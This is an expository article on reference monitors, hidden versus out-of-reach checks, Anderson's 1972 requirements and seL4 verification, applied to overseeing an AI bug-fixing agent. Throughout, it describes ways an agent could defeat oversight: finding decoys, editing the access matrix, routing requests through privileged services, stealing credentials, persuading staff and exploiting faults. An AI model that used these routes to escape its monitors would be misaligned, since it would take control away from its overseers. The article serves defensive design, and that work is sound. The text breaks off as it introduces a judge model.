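# Reference monitors and out-of-band oversight of AI systems

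## Hidden checks and monitors that an AI can know about but not reach

A reference monitor checks every attempt a program makes to use resources such as files, devices and network connections, and the program can't bypass or change the monitor. The idea comes from military computer security in the early 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share one machine. It applies to AI because companies now let AI systems run commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision, and such a system may do harm by mistake or by pursuing something its operators never intended.

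An operator can keep an AI from working around a check in two ways. One is to hide the check, so that the AI has no occasion to work around it because it does not know that it is being watched, or does not know where. The other is to assume that the AI knows everything about the check, including its source code, and to put the check where nothing the AI does can affect it. A shop uses the first approach when it employs a plain-clothes detective and the second when it buys a safe.

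### An agent with a shell, a file store and a network connection

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent is a language model connected to three tools: a shell, which runs typed commands; a file store, which holds both the source code and the payroll records; and a network connection for downloading software packages. The company wants the agent to change the code, stay out of the payroll records, and contact no outside server except the one that supplies packages. It also wants an accurate record of what the agent did.

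Computer security has a standard vocabulary for such wishes. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, divides a system into subjects, which are active and make requests, and objects, which respond to them. Rules state which operations each subject may perform on each object. For the company they look like this:

| Subject | Operation | Object | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
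| Agent | Write | Source code | Yes |
| Agent | Read | Payroll file | No |
| Agent | Send request | Package server | Yes |
| Agent | Send data | Any other server | No |
| Agent | Alter | Activity log | No |
| Administrator | Change | These rules | Yes |

Lampson's reference monitor is the guard that applies the rules. When a request arrives, the monitor identifies who made it, checks whether that subject may perform the operation, and allows or cancels the request, recording the event either way.

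A subject's privileges are the operations that the rules allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommend giving every program the fewest privileges that its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. But Lampson observed that on many systems, a program running on a user's behalf can open everything the user can open, on the assumption that it is unlikely to do intolerable damage. An engineer who starts the bug-fixing agent from her own account is making that assumption about the agent, which can then open the payroll data she has access to.

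On an ordinary computer, the kernel, the core of the operating system, can enforce such rules because the processor has two states. A program in user state can execute only ordinary instructions and reach only part of the memory, while a program in supervisor state can reach all the hardware. The agent's commands run in user state, so to open a file they have to call the kernel, which runs in supervisor state and can deny the request. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the simplest hardware for this. A register holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it. The hardware checks every memory reference against those two values, and only a program running with a "privileged state bit" switched on can change them.

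A hypervisor is software, usually with hardware support, that runs beneath several guest systems on one machine and keeps them apart. Each guest has its own kernel. If the agent finds a flaw in its guest's kernel and takes over the guest, it still has to get past the hypervisor to reach a payroll file in another guest.

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware (the software built into devices) and other software whose failure could break the company's rules. Lampson's test is whether the system could still do what its specification requires if a given component failed. If it could not, that component is trusted, and everything it depends on is part of the TCB too. In the example, the TCB includes the processor, the hypervisor and the program the administrator uses to edit the rules. Whether it includes the agent depends on the design. If the only thing keeping the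 agent out of the payroll is an instruction to stay out, the agent has to work for the rule to hold, so the entire language model is part of the TCB. Lampson advises confining security to a small kernel that depends on nothing else. He compares it to an elevator's brake, which stops the car if it exceeds a fixed speed, regardless of what the complicated machinery for scheduling and floor requests is doing.

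### Secrecy as a foundation

Now suppose the company relies on concealment. It adds a file to the store with a name that suggests administrator passwords, and an alarm goes off if the agent opens it. Or a script secretly copies the agent's commands into a folder with an inconspicuous name, for someone to read later. These hidden checks work only while the agent does not know of them or cannot find them. The technique is old. Saltzer and Schroeder mention Hollingsworth's suggestion to secretly plant apparent errors in a system and monitor attempts to exploit them, but they left it aside as a matter for counterintelligence.

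The classic case against relying on concealment comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without trouble. The system here means the tables, code books and machines. The key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change at will, must stay secret. Kerckhoffs argued that a system held by too many people is at risk in every engagement that one of them joins, even if no clerk takes bribes. He also recalled Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

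An AI deployment resembles the army in this respect. Thousands of copies of one model may run under the same check over many months, and a copy that stumbles on it can leave a note in a file that later copies read. Source code and design documents also describe the check, and the agent may have good reason to open some of them. The company can move its decoy after a discovery only if it learns that the decoy was found. Kerckhoffs doubted that an army on a long campaign would manage to change even its keys often enough, and a key is far easier to replace than a mechanism.

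Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, stated Kerckhoffs's principle as "The enemy knows the system", which the Tel Aviv University page *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes alongside the French original. The principle does not require designers to publish their method. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's articles online, points out that they need only treat it as public while creating it. An AI company can keep its monitoring code private and still follow the principle, provided that nothing would go wrong if the code leaked.

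Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to computing under the name "open design". They argued that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole design, and never on attackers' ignorance. They also argued that many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without endangering it, and that sceptical users can check for themselves that it suits their purpose. One can often calculate how many guesses it would take to find a key, but nobody can calculate the chance that an agent notices an oddly named folder in the same way. For example, trying every four-letter password takes 26⁴ = 456,976 attempts, and each extra letter multiplies that number by 26.

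They also recorded a dissent. People accustomed to military security generally accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of it, but some still wanted its design kept secret because secrecy makes a break-in harder and, especially, more likely to be detected. This seems right, since an intruder who doesn't know the design has to probe for weaknesses and is easier to notice. But the argument only supports adding secrecy to a mechanism that would work without it, and the decoy file relies entirely on secrecy.

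A designer can scramble a check's code to try to prevent an agent that holds it from learning anything by reading it. Cryptographers call this obfuscation, and Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, proved that no general method achieves its ideal form, a "virtual black box": whatever anyone can efficiently compute from the scrambled code, they could also compute by feeding the program inputs and looking at the outputs. The proof starts from two programs built around random secret strings, α and β. Program C returns β on the input α and zeros on every other input. Program D takes another program as its input and returns 1 if that program, run on α, gives β. Anyone who holds both texts, however scrambled, can run D on C and get 1. Anyone limited to queries would have to guess α or β, and so can almost never tell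 C from a program that returns only zeros. The code therefore reveals something that queries do not, and Barak and colleagues extend the argument to single programs. Their counterexamples are contrived, as they acknowledge, and the theorem leaves open both weaker guarantees and scramblers for restricted classes of useful programs. The best-known weaker guarantee is indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, derived it from four long-studied assumptions, after cryptanalysts had broken several of those behind earlier attempts. It is still far from practical use. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, puts the running time of such schemes above λ¹⁰, where λ, a measure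 of how hard the scheme is to break, is usually 100 or 120, so running one takes at least 10²⁰ steps. A faster design based on less tested assumptions, described in his *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), is still infeasible to run.

Even perfect obfuscation would leave the filter within the agent's reach, though it would keep the filter's contents secret. An obfuscated program can still be copied, as Buterin notes, so an agent that held the filter could try inputs on a copy until one passed. It could also delete the filter or send its data by a route that bypasses it.

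### Putting the monitor out of reach

Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. When the guard is a monitor that the agent knows about, the agent may read the monitor's instructions, but the design must prevent it from rewriting them, impersonating someone else or finding another way to reach the object.

How hard it is for an agent to interfere with a monitor depends on what the two share. A monitor is in-band to the extent that it uses the same hardware, communication channels or credentials as the agent, and out-of-band if the agent neither shares nor controls any of these. Suppose a small program reads the agent's commands and emails a warning when one mentions the payroll. If it runs under the agent's own account, the agent has the privileges to stop it, edit it or interfere with the email. If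 it runs under a separate account, the kernel enforces the separation between them. If it runs in the hypervisor, the agent can't reach it just by taking over the kernel of its own virtual machine. A company can put a network rule even further out of reach by enforcing it on a second machine, a gateway that all the agent's traffic has to pass through and whose administrator password has never been on the agent's server. The agent can then attack little except the way the gateway handles traffic. Lampson described an early relative of this arrangement, the Lock project, which gave access control to a separate, simple processor so that the rest of the computer could stay out of the trusted computing base (TCB).

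Cryptography can help detect tampering with data that has to remain within the agent's reach. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. An administrator can store the hash of an important file on a separate machine, so that the agent can't replace both the file and its hash. If she later copies the file to that machine and computes the hash again, she can detect a change of even a single character.

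A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The holder of a secret key computes it from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder signed that exact message. In Lampson's example, a simple trusted program displays a finished purchase order and asks the user to confirm it. Once the order is signed, neither the word processor that prepared it nor the system that stores it needs to be in the TCB. Similarly, a release server could accept the bug-fixing agent's code only if a human reviewer has signed it. The agent may know the whole procedure, but it does not have the reviewer's key, which is the only secret the procedure needs and the kind Kerckhoffs allowed.

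### What each approach gives up

A hidden check can catch conduct that a known one would not, since an agent that believes it is unobserved has no reason to behave well for an observer. If the agent opens the decoy password file, the company learns something it could hardly have learned from a file labelled as a test. But the check fails once the agent discovers it, and nothing alerts the company to the failure. A month without alarms may mean that the agent never looked for passwords or that it recognised the decoy in the first week, and the alarm log is identical in both cases. Secrecy also limits how many people can review the check for mistakes.

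A company can use both the gateway and decoys, but it matters which one it depends on. If the agent finds a decoy in the file store, the company loses only that decoy as long as the gateway is in place. Without the gateway, that discovery may remove the only safeguard keeping the payroll off the open internet.

The gateway blocks forbidden connections whether or not the agent has read its configuration. This protection depends entirely on the gateway's isolation, which is hard to establish because someone has to show that no unanticipated way in exists. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a negative requirement. When they wrote, penetration exercises had been run on many different general-purpose systems, and in every case users had been able to write programs that obtained information without authorization. The strength of isolation also can't be calculated the way a password's can. Where a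 systematic attack is logically impossible, an attacker waits for a hardware failure or searches for an implementation error, and Saltzer and Schroeder knew of no reliable way to estimate how long either would take.

An AI agent that can read a monitor's source code can search it for errors, tirelessly and in many copies at once. Reviewers can search the same code, also with the help of AI, but they have to find every serious error, while the agent needs only one. Their chances are much better with a thousand lines than with a million, which is why the 1972 formulation of the reference monitor requires a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. It also requires that the mechanism check every access and that the monitored program be unable to alter it.

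## The reference monitor and its three requirements

The 1972 formulation came from a study for the US Air Force. James P. Anderson, a consultant, ran it with a panel of specialists from universities, industry and government, chaired by Edward Glaser of Case Western Reserve University. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances, and some with none, to share a computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that no commercial system could support this safely. Air Force units therefore bought separate computers for separate jobs, ran classified work at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user for the most secret file on the machine. The panel put the cost of these workarounds at about $100 million a year.

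### A malicious user with a valid account

Computer security at the time mostly meant keeping outsiders out with locked rooms, guards and encrypted lines, and the panel thought those defences largely adequate. It worried instead about the "malicious user", who logs in with a valid account and writes programs to take over the operating system that is supposed to confine him. The panel chose this term to avoid arguments about motives, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk call for the same defence. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, noted that people often dismissed the threat as paranoid, even though it kept the Air Force from letting users with different clearances share a machine.

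An AI agent with a shell is in the malicious user's position because it has legitimate access and can write and run its own programs. The company can confine the agent without knowing whether a harmful command would come from an error, instructions an outsider planted in a web page, or the agent's own goals.

The panel thought it futile to add security to the systems the Air Force already owned, though this would have been the cheapest remedy. Commercial designers had built their controls on the assumption that any violation would be an accident. They had followed no common set of principles in placing checks, so nobody could list the places that needed one or confirm that each had it. After one successful break-in, programmers made more than 250 changes to a large operating system. The repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years, and a second team then broke in with less than one person-week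 of effort. Irvine adds in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* that vendors' repairs usually introduced new flaws. Anderson estimated that $500,000 of repairs would raise the cost of an attack from about $3,000 to about $8,000. The panel expected a complete redesign, at $10 million or more, to block such attacks altogether, but this was a forecast about a system it was asking the Air Force to build.

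The panel also rejected penetration tests as proof of security. In these exercises a "tiger team" of programmers tried to break into a system, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. The panel argued that even a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown, because the result depends so heavily on who is on the team. Tinto (1992), in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, later asked whether a test that finds no flaws reflects the quality of the system or the skill and endurance of the tester. The same doubt applies when a company's testers fail to get an AI agent past a check, and it grows if the agent is better at finding flaws than they are.

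### The access matrix

The panel wanted a design whose security could be established by argument. It drew on work by Butler Lampson and by G. Scott Graham and Peter Denning, who had described protection as a table. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) gives each subject a row and each object a column. The cell where they meet lists the operations the subject may perform on the object. The monitor grants a request by subject s to perform operation r on object o exactly when r is in A[s, o], the set of operations in the cell for s and o.

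Here is a small matrix for the company with the bug-fixing agent:

| | Source code | Payroll file | Package server | Access matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | – | connect | – |
| Payroll program | – | read, write | – | – |
| Administrator | read | – | – | read, write |

Suppose the agent has corrected a line of code and is about to save the file. Its command calls the kernel to open the file for writing. The processor switches to supervisor state at an entry point that the kernel's designers chose. The kernel looks up the command's subject in its own records and finds that it is the agent. It works out that the file name refers to source code, and reads the cell in the agent's row and the source code column. The cell contains "write", so the kernel opens the file, records the event and lets the command save the line.

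A few minutes later the agent searches the entire file store for the name of a function. When the search program reaches the payroll file, it calls the kernel to open the file for reading. The kernel again identifies the caller as the agent, because a program that the agent starts carries the agent's identity. This time the cell is empty, so the kernel returns an error and records the refusal. None of the file's contents enter memory that the agent can read. The administrator didn't have to foresee the search, because an empty cell denies access by default. Saltzer and Schroeder credited that default to Glaser, the panel's chairman, who had proposed it in 1965.

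This works only if the kernel can identify the source of each request. Lampson illustrated this with an idealised system in which processes, or running programs, communicate only by messages. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the first number, and the sender cannot affect it. Similarly, if the agent writes "request from the administrator" at the top of a command, the kernel will still check the agent's row.

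The administrator's payroll cell is empty too, but she can write to the matrix and so could give herself permission to read the file. Finding out who can reach an object therefore requires checking who can change the permissions, and who can grant others the power to change them. Lampson gave rules for such changes. A subject that owns an object can grant others access to it. Any other subject can pass on a permission only if that permission carries a mark called the copy flag. Leaving the flag off prevents an untested program from giving away access that it was lent. If the company added a second agent with its own row, the first agent could not share its access to the source code with the second unless someone had set that flag.

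Irvine describes the reference monitor concept as neutral about policy. An organisation decides what to protect, and the monitor enforces that decision, whether or not the permissions are sensible. If the administrator carelessly types "read" in the agent's payroll cell, even a perfect monitor will let the agent read the salaries. There are also some policies that no monitor can enforce.

### Tamperproof

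The reference monitor is an abstract idea. Anderson called the hardware and software that implement it the reference validation mechanism. His first requirement is that this mechanism be tamperproof, because a user who can alter it can make it approve anything. The requirement covers changes made by hand as well as by program. Tinto spelled out that it also covers the data the mechanism relies on.

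The kernel's data may be easier to reach than its code. Suppose an engineer, for convenience, keeps the access matrix in a configuration file in the source code folder. The agent is allowed to write to source code, so it can add "read" to its own cell for the payroll file. The kernel still checks every request, and its code may be short and free of bugs, but it looks up the altered cell and opens the payroll file.

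Tampering can also happen before the mechanism runs. The panel worried about "trap doors", hidden openings that a programmer leaves in software for later use. It had no evidence that anyone had planted one in a commercial system, but it saw no technical obstacle, because computer centres installed manufacturers' updates without question. It wanted staff with security clearances to write the security software in a controlled environment. It also wanted someone to certify the compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, or to check their output independently. By that standard, the company should not let its bug-fixing agent work on the monitor's code unless a reviewer whom the agent can't bypass approves each change.

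### Always invoked

The second requirement is that the system invoke the mechanism on every access. Anderson wrote that if designers suspend the check for a group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus. They must then be tamperproof and small enough to verify. According to the second volume, the check must apply even to the operating system.

Most systems of the time failed on this point. Their hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system needed access to everyone's memory, so it ran with this check suspended. Users' programs constantly called the operating system's routines, and in most systems a routine could not identify its caller. A malicious user could therefore get around the memory check by finding a privileged routine that would make the forbidden access for him.

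The company could open a similar gap with a backup service. Suppose the service may read the whole file store and will restore any file a caller names to the caller's own folder. If the agent asks for yesterday's payroll file, the service fetches it under its own authority. The monitor is intact and its code is correct, but it never receives a request from the agent to read the payroll.

People who built secure kernels after 1972 ran into this difficulty. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) recounts that the designers of KSOS, an early secure operating system, had to exempt many functions from the kernel's checks, including printing, programs that dump and restore files, and parts of a network interface. Under Anderson's rule, these "trusted processes" also had to be verified. But they could not be verified against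 the kernel's policy, because they were exempted so that they could break it, and it was unclear what standard should replace it.

Designers can also overlook an object. They first applied the checks to obvious stores of data such as files and memory segments. Boettcher and colleagues explain that designers soon discovered that a program with legitimate access to secrets could leak them at high rates through the kernel's own data structures, which nobody had thought could carry messages. Such a path is called a covert channel. To close it, designers had to analyze how information flowed through the mechanism itself.

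In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder stated the second requirement as a general principle called complete mediation, under which the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when ordinary protections may not be running. If the agent's server restarts and the agent starts before the monitor, the agent runs unchecked for a few seconds. If the administrator recovers from a crash by restoring last month's matrix, she also restores any permissions she has withdrawn since.

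Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of remembered permissions. Checking every access takes time, so designers are tempted to check once and reuse the answer. Suppose the kernel consults the matrix when the agent opens a file, then lets it read the file without further checks. If the administrator discovers an hour later that the file contains customers' addresses and withdraws the permission, the agent can still go on reading. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that cutting off access immediately may badly disrupt work in progress, but they insisted that a system that remembers the results of checks must update them whenever someone's authority changes. With an AI agent, even a short delay can matter. If a monitor refreshes its remembered answers every ten minutes and the agent makes 50 requests a second, up to 30,000 requests can go through after the administrator has withdrawn permission.

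### Small enough to verify

Anderson's third requirement is that the mechanism be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". The system's security depends on this one mechanism, so there is no basis for certifying the system as secure unless someone can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases and that the system always invokes it. In the second volume, Anderson went further and took "small enough" to mean that the mechanism could be proved correct. Researchers have since proved some small kernels correct.

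Testing alone is rarely enough to verify a reference monitor. With three subjects, four objects and three operations (read, write and connect), the matrix above allows 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 requests, and a tester could try them all in an afternoon. But if the monitor's answer can also depend on 64 bits of its internal state, there are 36 × 2⁶⁴ cases, or about 6.6 × 10²⁰, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 21,000 years. Reviewers therefore have to reason about the code, which they can do thoroughly only if it is short.

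When the mechanism is too large to analyse, nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements. Suppose the kernel contains an undiscovered error in how it handles very long file names. The error might make the kernel mistake the payroll file for source code and give the wrong answer. It might also make the kernel skip the check, so that the mechanism is no longer always invoked. Or it might make the kernel overwrite part of its own memory with the agent's data, so that the mechanism is no longer tamperproof.

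The panel proposed gathering the security functions into one small part of the operating system, the "security kernel". Most other services would run with only the rights of the user they were serving, so an error in one could expose only what that user could already reach. The panel also considered a kernel that gives each user a separate virtual machine, as a hypervisor does today, and recommended evaluating designs that spread the operating system over physically separate computers.

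### GCOS III

Anderson applied the three requirements to a commercial product, the GCOS III operating system on the HIS 635 computer. A bounds register in the hardware provided a kind of reference monitoring by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call GCOS III for essential functions such as input and output. Most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state with the bounds check suspended, so the check was not always invoked.

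GCOS III did not itself qualify as a reference validation mechanism. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, so it failed the requirement to be small enough to verify. Anderson thought the success of several penetration exercises was enough to show that it was not tamperproof either. He added that a similar criticism applied to every other system on the market.

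The requirements have changed little. Engineers of later high-security systems summarised them as NEAT: non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamperproof. "Evaluatable" corresponds to Anderson's "small enough", while "non-bypassable" makes explicit that information must have no route around the mechanism. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls has an entry for reference monitors, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, that repeats Anderson's three requirements almost word for word. However, none of the baselines listed there, the standard sets of controls for different kinds of system, includes it, even for high-impact systems. Irvine thought engineers knew how to build high-security systems, and blamed their scarcity on customers who accepted insecure products and managers who saw no profit in better ones. The history of KSOS suggests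 that at least part of the difficulty was technical.

### What the panel left out

Anderson explicitly stated the concept's assumptions. The system must correctly identify all its users at all times. Someone must physically protect the machine, its terminals and its storage media, and secure the communications between users and the system. The hardware must work properly or tolerate its own faults. The panel set these assumptions aside mainly because it believed existing techniques could deal with them, but a capable AI makes each one harder to satisfy.

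Authentication, the process of confirming a user's identity, connects a person to the programs that act for them. The bug-fixing agent is allowed to read all the source code, and programmers sometimes leave passwords there. If the agent finds the administrator's password and logs in with it, the monitor will work as designed but apply the administrator's row of the matrix to the wrong subject. Human intruders steal passwords too, but an agent can read every file it has access to and write a plausible message asking an engineer for a login. If an engineer started the agent from her own account, it doesn't need to steal a password, because the monitor can't distinguish the agent from her.

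In 1972, physical security meant locks and guards. An AI agent can't walk into a server room, but it may be able to bypass these protections by emailing a technician who has access and convincing him to move a cable or restart a machine with different settings.

The panel was uneasy that networked computers generally accepted one another's messages as valid on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure. It warned that a malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise them all, but it knew too little about the problem to offer a solution and recommended further research. An AI agent's file store, package server and approval system often communicate over a network. If the agent can send messages that the monitor accepts as the administrator's, it can change the matrix without altering the monitor's code.

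The panel reported that hardware faults had shown little effect on security in several large shared systems, apart from a few isolated incidents. But a fault that does no harm when it occurs at random may be useful to a program that is waiting for it. Suppose a fault that would let a program past the monitor occurs once in a thousand machine-years. A user on one machine would wait a thousand years for it on average, while ten thousand copies of an agent, each running continuously on its own machine, would encounter about ten a year.

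## Keeping the monitor small enough to verify

Nobody proved the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel correct until 2009, 37 years after Anderson set that standard.

### Security kernels and the Orange Book

Several teams tried in the meantime to build kernels they could verify. Walker, in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, listed security kernels for Unix, Multics and IBM's VM/370, along with KSOS. But the tools for reasoning about programs were primitive. A UCLA team building a secure Unix finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs in five person-years, according to *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009). The simplifications the team made for the proofs also slowed the kernel about tenfold.

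In 1983 the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, its criteria for grading the security of commercial systems. The top class, A1, required a formal specification of the trusted computing base (TCB) and an argument, formal where the tools allowed, that the specification was consistent with a mathematical model of the security policy. Honeywell's SCOMP, a minicomputer with added protection hardware, was the first system to reach A1. Even at A1, developers could show informally, rather than prove, that the code matched its specification. Walker had rated the step from specification to code as one of the two riskiest in the whole system.

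### The seL4 microkernel

Mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines of code, and *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. A microkernel applies the idea behind the Anderson panel's security kernel by keeping in supervisor state only what can't work anywhere else and running file systems, networking and device drivers as ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Its small size matters because verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work.

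seL4 controls access with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name an object and the operations the holder may perform on it. In effect, every program carries its own row of the access matrix. The bug-fixing agent would hold a capability for the source code and none for the payroll file. Heiser argues that this also prevents an agent from tricking a privileged backup service into fetching the payroll for it. To request a file, the agent would have to hand over a capability for it, which it doesn't have. A careless programmer could still write a service that accepts a file's name and uses its own capability, so the protection depends partly on how people build the services.

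### How a proof links specification to code

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each call to the kernel does. An executable specification, which a tool translated from a prototype, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third level is the C program. For example, the abstract specification lets the kernel choose any program that is ready to run, the executable one requires it to take the highest-priority program first, and the C code searches queues in memory.

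A refinement proof connects two levels. Write s for a state of the program, σ for a state of the specification, and R(s, σ) when the two correspond. The proof has to establish that

if R(s, σ) holds and the program can step from s to s′, then the specification can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

If the program starts in a state that corresponds to one in the specification, every later step has a counterpart there, so the program can never do anything the specification forbids. Klein and colleagues proved this correspondence first between the abstract and executable specifications, then between the executable specification and the C code. Together, the two proofs link the C code to the abstract specification.

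Suppose the specification returns an error for any request made without the right capability, but the C code skips the capability check when an argument is unusually large. The program can then reach a state where the request has succeeded, and the specification has no matching step. Nobody can finish the proof until someone fixes the code.

The model lets user programs change anything they can reach, in any way and at any time. The theorem therefore covers every program an agent could write, however capable the agent is, which testing could not do. It also implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

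Most of the labour went into proving more than 150 invariants, facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. One example is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The team wrote the proofs by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each logical step. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into research and reusable tools. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line.

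Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had found 16 defects in it. The verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code, but it broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year. This is a serious drawback for an AI monitor whose operators expect to revise it every few weeks, and a good reason to keep the parts that change often out of the verified core.

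### What the proof takes for granted

The seL4 Foundation, in *What the Proofs Assume*, lists the conditions under which the theorems hold:

| Assumption | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| Hardware works as modelled | No faults, tampering or operation outside its limits |
| Cache and address-translation management is correct | Routines that keep the processor's internal copies of data up to date |
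| Start-up code is correct | About 1,200 lines that put the kernel into its first valid state |
| The kernel's own view of memory is sound | People, not the proof checker, confirmed that the list of necessary conditions is complete |
| Devices do not overwrite the kernel | Hardware that can write to memory without going through the processor |
| No leaks outside the model | Timing above all; this affects only the proof that secrets stay secret |

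The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) removed that assumption with a tool that compares the compiled machine code with the C program. They also reported proofs that the kernel can stop programs from altering data or learning secrets without authorisation. By then the proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines, and Heiser puts the proofs at well over a million now. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, engineers completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors during 2026. They also proved the correctness, on RISC-V processors, of a version of the kernel that limits how much processor time each program can use. All of these proofs apply to a single processor core, whereas a server running AI agents usually has dozens.

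Timing leaks remain an open problem because two programs with separate memory still share the processor's caches, so one can signal to the other by affecting how fast it runs. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that, to prevent this, the kernel must either divide each shared component between the programs or reset it and wait for a fixed time before switching. The x86 and Arm processors his group examined lacked instructions for resetting some of these components. An experimental RISC-V processor now has the necessary instructions, and the timing proof is in progress.

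The kernel's known defects have mostly been in areas its proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed a flaw in cache maintenance that let a program with authority over memory mappings crash the whole system. The flaw was in every earlier version, and it affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct. The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the AI company Anthropic had reported a number of the problems it fixed.

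### Proofs written by AI

The effort needed to write proofs could fall quickly. Earlier attempts to automate the seL4 proofs with language models did poorly, with one solving 88 of 1,077 test theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. A small language model, trained on existing proofs, generates one step at a time. Isabelle tries the step, and other tools repair failed steps and discard any approach for which they find a counterexample. The system then continues from the most promising partial proof. If the search fails, a conventional automatic prover tries to finish the proof. When experts worked with the system, their proof-writing effort fell by 79.8% on average.

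If effort grows with the square of size, a fivefold reduction lets the same staff verify a specification about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large. A specification a hundred times as large would require a ten-thousandfold reduction, unless they could split the system into parts and verify each separately. The benchmark also supplied the theorems, whereas the original team had to work out which invariants to prove.

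General-purpose models can also help. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company Galois found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". Lean FRO (2026), which develops the Lean proof assistant, has since joined Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's messaging protocol and its code with AI assistance. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes agents that help write, test and verify whole systems built on seL4. People specify properties, validate them and audit the results at set points in his workflow.

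A proof checker accepts only valid steps, whoever wrote them, so a company could let an agent it distrusts write proofs about the monitor that oversees it. But the company has to keep control of the checker and the theorem, because an agent that can edit the definition of "authorised" can make the theorem true but useless as a guarantee.

### A correct mechanism can enforce a bad policy

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) uses a traffic light to illustrate the difference between a policy and the rule that implements it. The policy is that cars should not collide, and the precise rule for the light is that conflicting directions never have green at once. A light that stays red in every direction satisfies the rule, but drivers lose patience, start to ignore it, and collide. Similarly, a monitor that refuses nearly everything may satisfy its specification until an engineer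 gets tired of it and runs the agent from her own account.

Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic could say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is a third the size of the code and easier to reason about, and that whole classes of bugs can't occur in it. This is a good reply for errors such as misplaced pointers, but a short specification can still describe the wrong behavior. Sison points out that nobody has yet proved that seL4's specification delivers everything its English-language manual leads programmers to expect. The integrity theorem also assumes that the administrator hasn't given a program write access to another program it is supposed to be isolated from.

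Klein and colleagues left decisions about how to distribute memory entirely to ordinary programs outside the kernel. The team therefore had to prove only that the kernel's mechanism carries out those decisions, not that the decisions make sense. They noted that the program making the decisions remains in the trusted computing base (TCB). Engineers can, however, verify that program separately.

### When the judge is a learned model

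Suppose the company now lets its agent answer customers' emails. No access matrix can distinguish a helpful reply from one that deceives the customer, so the company uses a second language model, the judge, to classify each draft as harmful or harmless.

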